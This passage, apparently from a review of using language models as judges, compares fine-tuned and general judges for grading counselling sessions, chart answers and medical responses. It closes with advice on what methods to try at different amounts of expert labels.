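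Overfitting probably explains much of the difference that remains when nonverbal features are included. These features more than doubled the number of inputs, to 54, but the regression on the same set was trained on at most 68 sessions. Adding them lowered its correlation from 0.466 to 0.420 but hardly affected the regression fitted on the larger sets. Hallmen and André equalized the training size and the test groups only separately, so it is unclear whether any advantage would remain if both were equalized at once.

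A cautious reading is that labels from related courses were about as good as a course's own. That still helps a new course with no labels. But the three courses were all at one university, and the experts' rating forms covered similar techniques, such as paraphrasing and active listening. A form for judging legal advice would have much less in common with them.

One of the study's judges also improved without any labels for training. Its correlation rose from 0.321 to 0.418 when it scored qualities taken from the experts' rating forms instead of general qualities of dialogue.

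The combined system is better at ranking sessions than at grading them. For sessions that experts rated from 2 to 5, its average predictions ranged only from 3.28 to 3.94. Hallmen and André therefore recommend using it to find the weakest sessions, which a teacher should review first, rather than to grade students.

### When training for a field doesn't help

A model that is good at a field's tasks isn't necessarily able to judge other models' answers to them. *Can Large Vision-Language Models Fairly Evaluate Chart Comprehension and Reasoning?* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open models as judges of answers about charts. ChartGemma, which its developers had trained to answer questions about charts, scored 0% on every comparison because it didn't produce usable verdicts. Its base model also scored 0%, so the chart training hadn't caused the failure, but it hadn't fixed it either.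 When Laskar and colleagues later trained that base model on synthetic judgments, it reached 55.9% on VisText.

A model trained as a judge can also do well on some tasks in a field and badly on others. LLaVA-Critic had the highest pairwise accuracy of the 13 on both ordinary chart datasets, so a developer who looked only at those tests would have chosen it. The researchers then wrote 400 pairs of answers with similar content, in which only one answer followed detailed instructions about format and length. LLaVA-Critic chose that answer 45.5% of the time, compared with 87.0% for Qwen2-VL-7B, a general model of similar size.

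In medicine, the evidence for fine-tuning a judge is mixed. With PrecepTron, fine-tuning an open 32-billion-parameter model on physicians' scores worked better than putting the same examples in its prompt or using them to optimize the prompt. Neither kind of prompting consistently improved on the original model. But beating a prompted version of the same model is easier than beating the best general model available. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) concludes that fine-tuned judges lose some agreement with the strongest models but cost less, give reproducible results and can run inside a hospital. Where patient records can't leave the building, such a judge may be the better choice even if it is less accurate.

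### What to try with tens, hundreds or thousands of labels

With tens of labels, a developer should use most of them for testing. A test on 60 labels can show that a judge is wrong a third of the time, but not that it is slightly worse than another. The best starting point is a strong general model with the experts' criteria in its prompt. Adding a few examples to the prompt is easy to try, but can make the judge better on some criteria and worse on others. If the judge is mainly too lenient or too strict, correcting its scores with two or three parameters is safer than fine-tuning it. If a related field has labels, the developer can train on those and keep the local ones for testing.

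With hundreds of labels, the choice of method depends on whether the questions will change. For a fixed set of questions, putting past ratings in the prompt or training a small judge per topic can work very well, provided that each question or topic has its own ratings. For new questions, a LoRA adapter on a model that already judges well is worth trying, though the gains in *JudgePanel* suggest it will add a few points at most. The developer should keep at least 200 labels out of training and use them to compare the adapter with the unmodified model and with a simple correction. Dividing a few hundred labels among several specialist judges is usually a mistake, since accuracy fell even when researchers split a much larger dataset among eight judges.

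With thousands of labels, a developer can fine-tune a critic and still set aside the 700 or so needed for a margin of 3 points. None of these studies trained a judge on thousands of expert labels from one specialized field and compared it with the best general model, so it isn't known how much those labels would help. ChartJudge had almost 10,000 labels, but they came from another model. If most of the labels are synthetic, an expert should check a sample of both the positive and the negative ones, because the errors in electrocardiography were all in one of the two groups. The developer should also test the critic outside its field if users might apply it there, and plan to collect new labels later, since Singh and colleagues found that judges become less accurate as the models they evaluate improve.
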